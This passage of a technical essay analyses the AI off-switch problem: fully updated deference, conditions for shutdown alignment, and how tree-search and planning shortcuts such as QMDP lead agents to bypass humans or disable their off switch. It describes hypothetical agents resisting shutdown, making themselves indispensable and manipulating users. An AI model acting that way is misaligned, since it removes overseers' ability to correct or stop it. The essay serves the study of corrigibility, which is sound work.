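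Part of the problem is that the human can reject a proposal only by ordering a shutdown. Freedman and Gleave therefore add a third reply, which tells the agent to drop the proposal but stay on. A rational human would now order a shutdown only if the agent had nothing useful left to do, so the agent has no reason to disobey.

This solution also depends on the human not making mistakes. Suppose the second action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 a round, and the human gives the wrong reply one time in a hundred, independently each time. After an order to switch off, the agent is 99% sure that the second action is harmful too. It could still stay on, ask about that action in each of the next two rounds, and take it only if the human says yes both times. This plan is worth about 0.95, by a calculation that is not in the post, while switching off is worth 0. The agent loses nothing by asking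 again and has many rounds left to benefit from, so a 1% chance that the order was a mistake is enough to make staying on the better choice. Asking again would not help if the human repeated the same mistake every time.

### The problem of fully updated deference

The general form of this problem is the objection about fully updated deference mentioned earlier, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others raised. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI rules out blue paperclips but can't choose between the other two.

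An AI may be unsure which of two equally likely goals its programmer wants it to pursue. If it guesses, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it splits its effort evenly between them, it gets half of the possible value. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to pursue what they want, which is better than guessing as long as they achieve more than half of what the AI could have. With a million possible goals instead of two, they would need to achieve far less. Uncertainty therefore seems to give the AI a strong reason to accept shutdown.

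But the AI can also refuse to switch off, find out which goal is right, and pursue that goal itself. If it is more capable than people, this is better than letting them take over. An AI that expects to learn the answer later also has a reason to protect itself now. Designers can't avoid the problem by making human behaviour uninformative, because an attempt to press the switch would then be uninformative too.

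In an exchange with Yudkowsky that the essay also prints, Stuart Russell replies that the AI in the story is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its prior ruled out everything except office supplies. If the prior excluded the exact truth but included a goal 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value. He adds that staying on to observe is itself an action people might object to, for example if the AI were blocking a railway line. The AI would then have the usual reason to ask permission. If staying on were certain to be harmless, Russell doesn't see what the problem would be.

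Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen well before it is certain. The average of the goals it still considers possible could be very far from what people want. And even a perfect method for learning human values would produce an AI that does the right thing by itself, not one that people can correct.

According to the essay, the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nothing can correct. If the posterior is correct, Russell's position is stronger, because an agent that refuses to switch off does so only when it expects people to benefit, and on average they do. But people want an off switch mainly in case the posterior is wrong, and a fully updated agent would ignore the switch in that case too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* constructs games in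 which a faulty reward function leads the agent to ignore the switch.

Thorstad instead replies that a request to shut down is itself evidence, so an agent that receives one should think it more likely that carrying on would be catastrophic, especially if people can say how worried they are. The hotel example only partly supports this. A "no" would convince Rob that Alice probably disliked the hotel, but he would still book it. A request also wouldn't change the beliefs of an agent that thinks it already knows everything it could learn from the request.

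Gleave questions whether designers should want strict deference. In a comment on his post with Freedman, he says he would not want an assistant that asked for approval before every minor action. He would prefer one that asked only when it was really unsure, provided its uncertainty was well calibrated. Freedman and Gleave also point out that the disobedient agents in their examples mostly pause or ask again and are unlikely to do what the human has just refused. Such disobedience is a much milder failure than the one in the paperclip story, but their evidence comes from very simple games in which the agent has the right set of possible rewards.

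### When such an agent does shut down

Carey and Everitt identify conditions under which an agent that learns and pursues human preferences will shut down when it should. They call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever doing so is better for the human, judged by what the human knows. They prove that an agent in an assistance game is shutdown aligned if:

1. it can work out the human's values from what it has observed by the time it decides
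2. its decision controls whether it actually shuts down
3. the human never requests a shutdown that isn't needed
4. it knows everything the human has observed.

Several of the agents described above fail these conditions. Alice's mistaken refusals violate the third, and the file-deleting assistant violates the fourth because it can't see which version the computer has. The first condition describes an agent with no relevant uncertainty left. Such an agent shuts down because it has worked out that it should, without needing the human's request.

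A shutdown-aligned agent can therefore be disobedient. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it has worked out what the user really wants. But if the user's values changed so that they simply wanted to be obeyed, the chatbot would keep doing the opposite of what they asked, leaving them worse off than if it had shut down.

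Carey and Everitt add further conditions to guarantee a limited form of obedience as well. The agent must not shut down in every case. Whenever the human requests a shutdown, or fails to request one that is needed, the agent must think it possible that shutting down is the better option. If the agent already knows the human's values and everything the human has seen, every request therefore has to be justified. Finally, the agent must be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. An agent running an electricity network might fail to meet the condition unintentionally, since switching it off suddenly could be dangerous.

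An agent that meets all these conditions obeys the shutdown requests that actually arise, but Carey and Everitt don't show that it would obey every request it could receive. They also say that the conditions hold only in restricted circumstances, and that agents in assistance games can often fail to follow shutdown instructions.

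## How does sampled tree search value waiting for the human?

Tree search estimates the value of waiting correctly if it runs for long enough. If it stops early, it can misjudge whether waiting is the better choice, and some versions err mostly towards bypassing the human. The direction of the error depends on how the search simulates the human's reply.

### Why planners sample at all

The hardness result of Fern and colleagues applies even to the simpler kind of assistance, where the person follows a set rule and doesn't adapt to the assistant. The problem is hard because the assistant has to choose moves that work for many possible goals at once. If it knew the goal, it would face an ordinary planning problem.

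The proof turns a logic puzzle, a formula made of many clauses, into an assistance problem. The person's hidden goal is to make one randomly chosen clause true. The person and the assistant take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false, and the person decides by tossing a coin. The assistant can be sure of the reward only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true however the coins land. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

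Planning is even harder when the person adapts to the robot, as in the kitchen example. The planner has to pair each robot move with a *decision rule*, which lists what the human would do for every possible θ.

In the hotel example, suppose U takes ten equally likely values, −5, 5, 15 and so on up to 85, instead of any value from −10 to 90. Booking at once is still worth 40, and asking a reliable Alice is still worth 40.5. A decision rule gives a yes or a no for each of the ten values, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. Rob has three moves (book, ask or switch off), so there are 3,072 combinations of rule and move. Nearly all of the rules are absurd, such as refusing only the best hotel, but a standard POMDP solver still has to evaluate them.

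### POMCP step by step

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced the best-known sampling method for such problems, POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning). POMCP is designed for POMDPs in general, and in an assistance game with a fixed human model it works as follows.

1. Draw one θ from the posterior.
2. Choose a robot move with the UCB1 rule, given below.
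3. Pass the move and θ to a simulator, which returns the human's reply, the next state and the reward. The human model is part of the simulator.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the simulation reaches a history (a sequence of moves and replies) that isn't yet in the tree. Add that history, then finish the episode with a *rollout*, in which a simple rule, often random choice, picks the robot's moves.
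5. Add up the rewards and use the total to update the average for every move made inside the tree.

UCB1 picks the move *a* with the highest value of

V(ha) + c · √(log N(h) / N(ha)),

where *h* is the history so far, V(ha) is the average return from simulations that made move *a* after it, N(h) and N(ha) count the visits, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. When time runs out, the robot makes the move with the highest average, without the bonus.

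POMCP stores the posterior as a collection of *particles*, each a guess at the hidden state, and step 1 picks one at random. After a real human action, POMCP updates the collection by simulation instead of applying Bayes' rule directly. It draws old particles, simulates what a person with each particle's θ would do, and keeps the particles whose simulated action matches the real one.

In the kitchen example, suppose half of the particles stand for soup and half for a sandwich, and the person reaches for a tomato. Simulated soup-lovers reach for a tomato six times in ten, and simulated sandwich-lovers one time in ten. Of every 1,000 particles drawn, about 300 soup particles and 50 sandwich particles match the person's action and are kept, so the estimated probability of soup is 86%, the same as Bayes' rule gave. With enough particles, the estimate approaches the exact posterior, but over a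 long episode the collection can lose possibilities that are still needed.

This lets POMCP handle very large problems. Silver and Veness ran it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. With some built-in knowledge of good moves, it scored about 300 points, compared with 230 for rollouts that used the same knowledge but no tree. In the game Battleship, however, the tree helped only slightly. They attributed this to small differences between the values of the moves and large variation in the returns. Rob's choice has both features, since his options differ by 0.5 while a single booking can return anything from −5 to 85.

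### Ten simulations of the hotel decision

The table traces a search in the ten-value hotel example, with a simulated Alice who says yes exactly when the hotel would benefit her. The search tries each move once and then follows UCB1. Silver and Veness set *c* to the highest return minus the lowest, which here is 85 − (−5) = 90. The draws of U are invented, and the other entries follow from the rule.

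| Simulation | U drawn | Move | Alice's reply | Return | Average for booking | Average for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | Book | – | 35 | 35 | – |
| 2 | 65 | Ask | Yes | 65 | 35 | 65 |
| 3 | 15 | Switch off | – | 0 | 35 | 65 |
| 4 | −5 | Ask | No | 0 | 35 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 45 | Book | – | 45 | 40 | 32.5 |
| 6 | 25 | Book | – | 25 | 35 | 32.5 |
| 7 | 75 | Switch off | – | 0 | 35 | 32.5 |
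| 8 | 55 | Ask | Yes | 55 | 35 | 40 |
| 9 | 15 | Ask | Yes | 15 | 35 | 33.75 |
| 10 | 85 | Book | – | 85 | 47.5 | 33.75 |

After three simulations, each move has one visit and a bonus of 94. Adding the bonus to each move's average gives asking a score of 65 + 94 = 159, booking 129 and switching off 94, so the search picks asking for the fourth simulation. By the seventh, the bonus for switching off has grown enough for the search to try it again, despite its average of 0.

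If the search stopped after ten simulations, Rob would book without asking. Booking's estimated value is almost 14 higher than asking's, although asking is really better by 0.5. The estimates are wrong because booking happened to get the best draw and never got the bad one.

Asking helped only in the fourth simulation, where Alice's refusal avoided a loss of 5. Yet that simulation halved the average for asking, by adding a return of 0 to one of 65. The benefit appears only when asking is compared with booking on the same draw. If the search had tried both moves on all ten draws, booking would have averaged 41 and asking 41.5, which is the correct margin.

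### One draw for the answer and the reward

With more simulations, these accidents average out and the estimated value of asking converges to 40.5. This convergence depends on using the same θ throughout each simulation. The simulated Alice then says no based on the same U that Rob would have received by booking, so her refusals remove the bad outcomes.

Suppose a programmer instead drew one value of U to produce Alice's reply and a fresh one from the original posterior to set the reward. The planner would then treat Alice as the person who approves 90% of bookings at random. The estimated value of asking would converge to 36, and Rob would book without asking no matter how long the search ran.

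Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, prove that one draw per simulation is enough. They studied BAMCP, an algorithm related to POMCP for agents that don't know how their environment behaves. A planner could update its posterior after every simulated reply and draw again from it, but this is slow. Their lemma shows that drawing once at the start gives the same distribution at each point in the tree as redrawing would, because the simulated replies separate the draws into groups. In the hotel example, the simulations that pass through "yes" are those with U from 5 to 85, which average 45, and the ones that pass through "no" all have U = −5, which are the same two groups that Bayes' rule gives.

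The lemma requires the planner to choose the robot's moves without using the sampled θ. This matters for deference because a simulated Rob who could see U would book only the good hotels and have nothing to learn from Alice.

### A planner for people who adapt

A fixed human model can't represent a person who changes their behaviour because they know the robot is learning from it. Malik and colleagues' 2018 method can plan for such people without considering every decision rule.

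An exact solver works backwards from the end of the game. When it evaluates a robot plan, the robot's response to each human action is already fixed, so the solver can work out which action is best for a person with a given θ and drop the others. This is the *modified Bellman update*, named after the standard equation for computing values backwards. In the hotel example, it compares "yes", worth U, with "no", worth 0, for each value of U. This reduces the 1,024 decision rules to one and the 3,072 combinations to Rob's three moves. The update also works for a noisily rational human, provided the person's choices depend on the values of their actions.

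In the kitchen with two ingredients and three possible recipes, the exact method took 0.111 seconds to solve the problem, compared with 394.5 seconds for the standard method. With four recipes, the exact method took 0.158 seconds, while the standard method ran out of memory.

The planner for larger kitchens is an adapted version of POMCP. A sampling planner can't work backwards from the end, so at each point in the tree it keeps a running estimate of how well each human action has turned out for each θ. The simulated human chooses using these estimates plus an exploration bonus, as the simulated robot does. The right meal was worth 1 before discounting, and with four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 samples, the adapted planner averaged 0.631, against 0.429 for ordinary POMCP, with a spread of about 0.2 around each figure. In the largest kitchens, with six or seven ingredients, the adapted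 planner was the only one of three sampling methods to solve the problem within 30,000 samples.

These experiments measured how well the pair cooked. Neither the kitchen test nor the second test, which involved a Mars rover, included an off switch.

### The early bias against waiting

The adapted planner has to learn how the human would reply. In rollouts, it picks both players' actions uniformly at random. Inside the tree, it has to try each reply for each θ before its estimates can show which is better. At first, the simulated Alice therefore says yes about half the time, whatever the hotel is worth. This makes asking look worth half of 40, or 20. Booking doesn't depend on her reply, so its expected estimate is 40 from the start. A search that stops at this point will usually book without asking her.

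The bias fades slowly because the estimated value of asking is an average over every simulation in which Rob asked, including those in which Alice gave the wrong answer. If a share ε of her simulated answers is wrong at every value of U, the average value of asking is 40.5 − 41ε, the same formula as for a real Alice who misleads Rob. Asking has the highest estimated value only once fewer than about 1.2% of all her simulated answers are wrong.

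There are ten simulated Alices, one for each value of U, and each has to try the wrong answer at least once. Those ten mistakes add up to a loss of 410. Even with no further mistakes, asking would need 410/0.5 = 820 visits for its estimated value to match that of booking. It takes longer in practice because UCB1 keeps retesting answers that have done badly. The table gives the expected estimates for *c* = 90. The figures come from applying the rule to the ten-value example, not from Malik and colleagues, and assume that each value of U comes up equally often.

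| Simulations that asked | Estimated value of asking | Value of booking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | about 31 | 40 |
| 820 | about 37 | 40 |
| 35,000 | about 40 | 40 |
| No limit | 40.5 | 40 |

The estimated value of asking the human catches up with that of booking after about 35,000 visits. By then the search has simulated booking about as often, for a total of roughly 70,000 simulations for a single yes-or-no question. Until then, the search tends to favor bypassing the human, even though the human never makes mistakes.

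The search has the information it needs much sooner. After 20 visits, two for each value of U, it has recorded what both answers lead to for every value. Taking the better answer each time would give exactly 40.5. The delay occurs because the search also averages in the exploratory mistakes.

Reducing *c* would make the simulated Alice settle on the right answers sooner, but the planner uses the same constant for Rob's moves. With *c* = 0, if the simulated Alice wrongly refused the first time Rob asked, asking would have an average of 0. The search would then never try asking again as long as booking's average stayed positive.

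More possible values of θ also worsen the problem, because the planner learns the human's replies separately for each one. If U could take any value between −10 and 90, almost every draw would be new, and the estimated value of asking would stay near 20 however long the search ran. The same would happen with the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in Minecraft, where AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict human actions.

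A fixed human model in the simulator removes this bias from the one-round game. The ten-simulation trace used such a model, and Alice answered correctly from the start. But the planner then can't represent a person who adapts to it, and its estimate is only as accurate as the human model.

### When the benefit of asking comes later

A correct model of the human isn't always enough in a longer game. If Rob has to act on Alice's answer himself, a rollout that picks his next move at random makes no use of the answer. He would book half the time whether she said yes or no, and asking would again look worth 20.

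Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found this problem in experiments. Their agent can't see the rewards it earns unless it gives up some reward to look, much as an assistant might interrupt someone to ask how it is doing. In one test, it chose between two slot machines that paid out 20% and 80% of the time, and each look reduced its total reward by 0.5. With 30 plays, an ideal agent looks the first few times. BAMCP, with 200,000 simulations per decision, almost never looked.

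They describe a vicious circle in BAMCP, whose rollouts follow a simple learner trained on the agent's real observations. The learner can't improve until the agent gives up some reward to look. But the agent won't look until its simulations show a benefit, and they show none because the untrained learner doesn't use the information.

Schulze and Evans improved the method by letting the learner train within each simulation and by averaging several rollouts before expanding the tree. The improved search came close to the best possible score in games of more than about 15 plays. In a 15-play game, though, it still rated not looking as better after 100,000 simulations. Looking was worthwhile only if the agent then played almost perfectly, and in most simulated continuations it didn't. In their hardest test, a 250-step task, the improved search scored 32.9, while an agent that simply looked the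 first few times it tried each action scored 42.9.

The agent in these experiments had no off switch and lost reward for each look, whereas asking carries no penalty in the off-switch game. But the experiments show that tree search can undervalue a question, even with a correct posterior, if the simulated agent doesn't use the answer well.

A search is therefore too shallow if its tree stops before the answer changes what happens. Each simulation adds at most one history to the tree. In the three-ingredient kitchen, the two players have 16 combinations of actions per turn, so covering every possibility takes 4,368 histories for three turns and 69,904 for four. 30,000 simulations therefore can't cover the fourth turn. UCB1 searches deeper along promising branches, but its estimates of their value come partly from rollouts, so it may explore too little of the branch that begins with a question.

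*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Munos, 2014) shows that in a tree with two moves at each point and a depth of D, the worst-case loss during the search can grow like D − 1 nested exponentials. At a depth of four, that expression is already about 3.8 million. Guez and colleagues note that such cases arise when the best plan lies in a part of the tree that mostly looks poor. Asking the human can look poor early in the search, when the agent wastes the answer in most of the simulated continuations.

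### What convergence promises

Silver and Veness proved that if the posterior is correct and *c* is suitable, POMCP's estimates converge to the true values, with an average error of order log N / N after N visits. Malik and colleagues extended the theorem to their planner, which updates its estimates of the human's values as it searches. An agent that could search forever would therefore defer whenever an exact planner with the same posterior and human model would.

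The stated rate depends on a flawed proof. Both theorems rely on a 2006 analysis of tree search by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, which treats certain quantities as independent when they aren't. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) showed this in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also reports the flaw. Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a search with a different exploration bonus, with an error of order 1/√N plus a term for errors in the values at the edge of the tree. For N = 30,000, 1/√N is about 17 times as large as log N / N.

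Their proof applies when moves have predictable results. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends it to random results with fixed probabilities. The extended proof suits a planner with a fixed human model, because each human reply then has a fixed probability at each point in the tree. It doesn't directly cover Malik and colleagues' planner, in which the simulated human's behaviour changes as the search learns.

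Even a correct rate would give little information about the bias at a particular budget, because it leaves out a constant. In the hotel example, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to log N / N. After 35,000 visits, log N / N is 0.0003, but the bias is 0.5, about 1,700 times as large.

BAMCP is slow to decide between options of nearly equal value. Guez and colleagues tested it on a choice between a sure payment and a gamble, where they could calculate the right answer, and it converged slowly when the options were worth 10.088 and 10.084, for example. Rob's margin is larger than that, but it shrinks as he becomes more confident that Alice will like the hotel.

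Tree search is an *anytime* method, which means that it can stop at any moment and return the move with the best average so far (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021, *Monte Carlo Tree Search*). This is useful for a robot that has to act quickly, but the same robot with the same posterior might bypass the human after one second of planning and defer after a minute. Cömer and colleagues' result can be used to calculate how many simulations are enough, but the calculation requires an estimate of the gap between the best move and the second best. When asking and booking are Rob's two best moves, that gap is the size of the margin for waiting, which the search is meant to estimate.

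## Which planning shortcuts remove the reason to wait?

Tree search with a correct model of the human correctly decides whether to defer if it runs for long enough. Some planning methods that use less computation don't, however long they run, because they leave out part of the value of waiting. An agent may bypass a human whom an exact planner would consult if the agent plans on the average reward, acts on a single sample from its posterior, or treats approval and reward as unrelated. QMDP, which plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, assigns the correct value to waiting but can assign a higher value to disabling the off switch.

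The second hotel example shows how the shortcuts differ. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, regardless of the stakes, asking is worth 40.5 − 0.41 = 40.09, so an exact planner still asks. The five-number formula of Wängberg and colleagues gives the same figure. The table applies each shortcut to this choice. Its entries are calculated from the methods' definitions, not taken from experiments.

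| Planning method | Best alternative to asking | Asking a reliable Alice | Choice | Asking an Alice who errs 1% of the time | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 40 (book) | 40.5 | Ask | 40.09 | Ask |
| Average reward | 40 (book) | 40 | Tie | 39.6 | Book |
| Posterior sampling, U drawn above 0 (90% of draws) | U (book) | U | Tie | 0.99 × U | Book |
| Posterior sampling, U drawn below 0 (10% of draws) | 0 (switch off) | 0 | Tie | 0.01 × U | Switch off |
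| Approval rate times average reward | 40 (book) | 36 | Book | 35.68 | Book |
| QMDP, with an extra move | 40.5 (disable the switch and pause) | 40.5 | Tie | 40.09 | Disable the switch |

These shortcuts also fail when the exact planner's margin is much larger than the 0.09 here. In the first hotel example, where U runs from −40 to 60, asking an Alice who errs 1% of the time is worth 17.74 and booking at once is worth 10. A planner that uses the average reward still books, because it values asking at 9.9. The other shortcuts fail in that example too.

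In the second example, booking without asking lowers Alice's reward by 0.09 on average, so a test that measured only her total reward would probably miss the problem.

### Planning on the average reward

This method replaces Rob's whole range of values with its mean, 40, before comparing his moves. Rob then plans as if the hotel were certain to be worth 40 to Alice, so his calculation leaves out the possible loss that her refusal would prevent. Like an agent that is certain of its reward, he never gains by waiting. A reliable Alice would agree to the booking, so asking and booking tie. If she errs 1% of the time, asking is worth 0.99 × 40 = 39.6, so Rob books without asking.

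The shortcut is harmless when there is nothing left to learn, but here Alice hasn't answered yet.

Rob also bypasses an Alice who errs mostly on close calls. Suppose she is noisily rational with β = 5. She then refuses a hotel worth 5 about 27% of the time and one worth 40 about once in 3,000. An exact planner would ask her, because asking beats booking by about 0.18. Rob plans on the average reward, so he calculates that asking is 0.013 worse than booking.

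*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the human sends the robot a signal about their preferences. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty.

### Acting on a single sample

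Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, keeps the whole posterior but uses only one draw from it for each decision. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent draws one parameter from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that parameter were the true one. Tree search also draws one parameter per simulation, but it averages many simulations before choosing an action.

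U is positive in 90% of draws, and Rob then treats the hotel as certainly good. In the other 10%, he treats it as certainly bad. If Alice is reliable, asking her is as good as his best alternative on every draw, so he would always defer if he broke ties in favor of asking. If she makes any mistakes, asking is worse than his best alternative on every draw, so he books the hotel 90% of the time and switches himself off the other 10%.

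Rob's choice doesn't depend on what Alice wants. Booking at random 90% of the time is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, less than the 40 he could expect if he ignored his uncertainty and always booked.

Posterior sampling can also make an agent take an action that is harmful on average under its own posterior. Suppose U runs from −90 to 10, so that booking is worth −40 on average. An exact planner would still ask Alice if she erred 1% of the time, again with a margin of 0.09, and would never book without asking. A posterior sampler draws a positive U one time in ten, and when it does, it books without asking.

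*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) illustrates the underlying problem with an example. One of *k* ordinary actions gives a reward of 1 each time and the rest give 0. Another action, the *revealing action*, gives a reward of at most 1/2, but that reward shows which ordinary action is the good one. Posterior sampling never chooses it, because it is not the best action for any known θ. With 100 ordinary actions, the sampler takes about 50 rounds on average to find the good one, whereas using the revealing action once would have been enough. Asking an imperfect human is similar, because an agent that already knew U would never ask.

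The method does well in many other problems because it tries every action that might be best and gradually drops those that perform poorly. This requires the agent to observe the results of its trials and survive the bad ones, but an off switch is meant to prevent some of those trials.

### Separating approval from reward

Rob could also estimate how often Alice approves and how much a booking is worth, then multiply the two. Even if both estimates are correct, the product, 0.9 × 40 = 36, is what asking would be worth if she approved 90% of bookings at random. If she errs 1% of the time, her approval rate falls to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2%, and the product falls to 35.68.

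This planner ignores the covariance between Alice's approval and U, so no amount of extra uncertainty about U would make it prefer to ask.

A programmer could make this mistake by accident. If one neural network predicts whether the human will approve, another predicts the reward, and neither accounts for the other's output, multiplying their predictions loses the covariance. Whether AssistanceZero avoids this depends on how its search combines the two predictions. One check is the planner's expected reward after a simulated "yes", which should be 45 in this example. A value of 40 would mean the planner has lost the correlation.

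### QMDP and the option to pause

Michael Littman and colleagues introduced QMDP in 1995. It first works out how much each action would be worth if the hidden state were known, and then averages over the posterior:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) · Q(θ, a).

Here *b* is the posterior and Q(θ, a) is the value of taking action *a* now and then acting perfectly with full knowledge of θ. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that this method in effect assumes all uncertainty disappears after one step, and that it gives an upper bound on the true value.

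QMDP makes no error in the one-round off-switch game. It wrongly assumes that Rob will know U after his first action, but once he has asked, Alice makes the decision and he has no later choice that this knowledge could improve. The method correctly predicts her answer for each U, and the average value of asking is 40.5, or 40.09 if she errs 1% of the time.

In a variant of the example, Rob can also disable the switch and do nothing this round, then either book or switch himself off in the next. If he learns nothing in the meantime, this move is worth 40, because he will end up booking. QMDP assumes that he will know U by the next round and will book only if the hotel is good, so it values the move at 40.5. That equals the value of asking a reliable Alice and exceeds the value of asking one who makes mistakes.

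Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about this move in agents that have another source of information, but a QMDP planner has an incentive to make it even without one. QMDP assumes the agent will be fully informed in the future but models the human's errors accurately, so it favors moves that leave later decisions with the agent.

If Rob can pause more than once, he knows no more in the next round, and pausing again looks worth 40.5. Unless there is a deadline or a discount of more than about 1.2% a round, he never books, and Alice gets nothing.

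*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) criticizes QMDP using a standard puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward of 100 is behind the other. Listening costs 1 and reveals where the tiger is. They argue that a QMDP planner would never listen, because an agent that knew where the tiger was would have no reason to. The planner would open a door at random, which is worth 50, even though listening first is worth 99.

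Arora and colleagues' formula for QMDP gives a different result. It assigns a value of 50 to opening either door and −1 + 100 = 99 to listening, so the planner listens. But it would assign the same 99 to any one-turn action with a reward of −1, even one that gave no information. If the planner could do nothing for a turn without a penalty, the formula would value that at 100, and the planner would never listen. Their general theorem assumes that the planner takes only actions that are best in some fully known state, which is true of posterior sampling but not of QMDP.

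QMDP assigns no value to information itself. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that any reduction in a QMDP planner's uncertainty is incidental. If asking a question delays the task at least as long as a penalty-free pause and slightly annoys the person, the planner ranks the pause higher.

Real assistive robots use QMDP. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) applies it to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick, for instance to pick up a bite of food. The robot doesn't know which bite the person wants, but it can start moving toward several at once. People reached their goals faster and with less joystick input than with a system that helped only once it was confident of the goal. In the feeding task, the comparison system helped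 only 31% of the time.

Javdani and colleagues consider QMDP suitable here because the person is always giving input, so the robot learns without having to ask. Under QMDP, the robot also never works against the person just to see how they react, and the method is fast enough to update the robot's motion 50 times a second. To simplify further, their planner assumed that the person would give no more input and the robot would finish alone. This assumption does little harm when the person keeps hold of the joystick and the robot replans constantly. In the off-switch game, it would leave Alice's veto out of the robot's calculation.

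### Treating people as if they were acting alone

The shortcuts so far misuse a correct posterior. A robot can also save effort in forming its posterior by assuming that people act as they would if no robot were watching. But this assumption can leave people unable to tell the robot what they want, as in the block-building task that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyze.

In that task, the person and the robot have already stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the person going first. Target A needs both new blocks at the side, while target B needs one at the side and one on top. Let *b* be the probability the robot assigns to A before the person moves.

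Someone building A alone would always choose the side. Someone building B alone could start with either block, so a *literal* robot, which assumes that people act as if alone, expects them to choose the side half the time. After a side move, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is a ceiling on what the robot can learn from one move. It assumes a perfectly rational person, and a noisier one lowers it. A prior of 20% rises to 33%, and a prior of 1% to just under 2%. More generally, suppose A has *k* equally good moves, all of which are among the *m* equally good moves for B. The ceiling is then mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). If the two sets are identical, the robot learns nothing from the move.

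At a prior of exactly 1/3, the ceiling is 1/2. At any lower prior, a person who wants A can't get it. If they place a block at the side, the robot still assigns B a higher probability and puts its block on top, which completes B. If they place a block on top, the robot puts its own at the side, which also completes B.

### A robot that expects to be taught

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a *pragmatic* robot, which assumes that people choose their moves partly to inform it. It interprets a move in three steps:

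1. It works out how a literal robot would respond to each possible move.
2. It works out which move a person with each goal would choose if they expected those responses. This is the *pedagogic*, or teaching, person.
3. It updates its posterior as if the real person were choosing in this way.

Suppose the prior for A is 20%, and each correct block earns a point while each wrong one loses a point. The literal robot in step 1 must be slightly noisy, so that it usually but not always picks the better response. At one of the noise levels that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use, it follows a side move with another side move 34% of the time, which would ruin B, but follows a top move with another top move only 12% of the time. Someone who wants B should therefore start on top, for an expected 1.76 points, rather than at the side, for 1.32. If the pragmatic robot assumes the person is perfectly rational,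 a single side move therefore raises its probability for A from 20% to 100%.

Malik and colleagues found similar signals in their kitchen, though they hadn't designed them in. The robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. A person who wants soup prepares a tomato, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would be odd for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the person doesn't want soup. Waiting also doesn't delay the meal, because two cooks need two turns to prepare three ingredients anyway. In a set of kitchens with three ingredients, pairs that signaled like this always made the right meal, while pairs with a literal robot and a person who didn't teach failed up to half the time.

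Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the three steps give an optimal pair of strategies for the whole game under these conditions:

- Each goal has its own best signaling moves, which it shares with no other goal.
- Signaling is free, in the sense that the pair can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- Both players are rational, in the limit where their noise goes to zero.

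The proof is that the robot is certain of the goal after the signal, so the pair achieves everything a fully informed pair could, and no strategy can do better. QMDP's assumption that uncertainty will vanish after one step holds in these games because the person's move reveals the goal, though the assumption is usually too optimistic. The method also runs quickly, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of moves for each player, and it detects when a game doesn't meet the first two conditions.

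The third condition is hard to meet when the robot starts out confident. With a prior of 20% for A, the pragmatic robot changes its mind after one side move if it assumes people who want B choose the better opening about 77% of the time. With a prior of 1%, the two openings differ by only 0.017 points for someone who wants B, and the robot has to assume people get even this choice right 99% of the time. These figures were calculated from the paper's formulas at the same noise level as before. The result that a person can steer the robot from any starting belief therefore holds fully only if that person is perfectly rational.

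Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use "corrigible" to mean that a person can steer the pragmatic robot toward any goal, and their model has no off switch. The person moves first in every round, so the robot never has to choose between waiting for an answer and acting without one. A robot that becomes certain after one of the person's moves would also have no reason to defer afterwards, and if that move was a mistake, later moves could not correct the robot's belief. Their only test is a computer analysis of the two-target block task, with no human participants.

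### If people don't teach

The pragmatic robot depends on people behaving like teachers. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it is safer not to assume this. In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement beside some grass and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A teacher who knew it was allowed would walk on the grass to show it. A robot that expects teaching therefore takes the pavement route as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden, although the person may not have cared.

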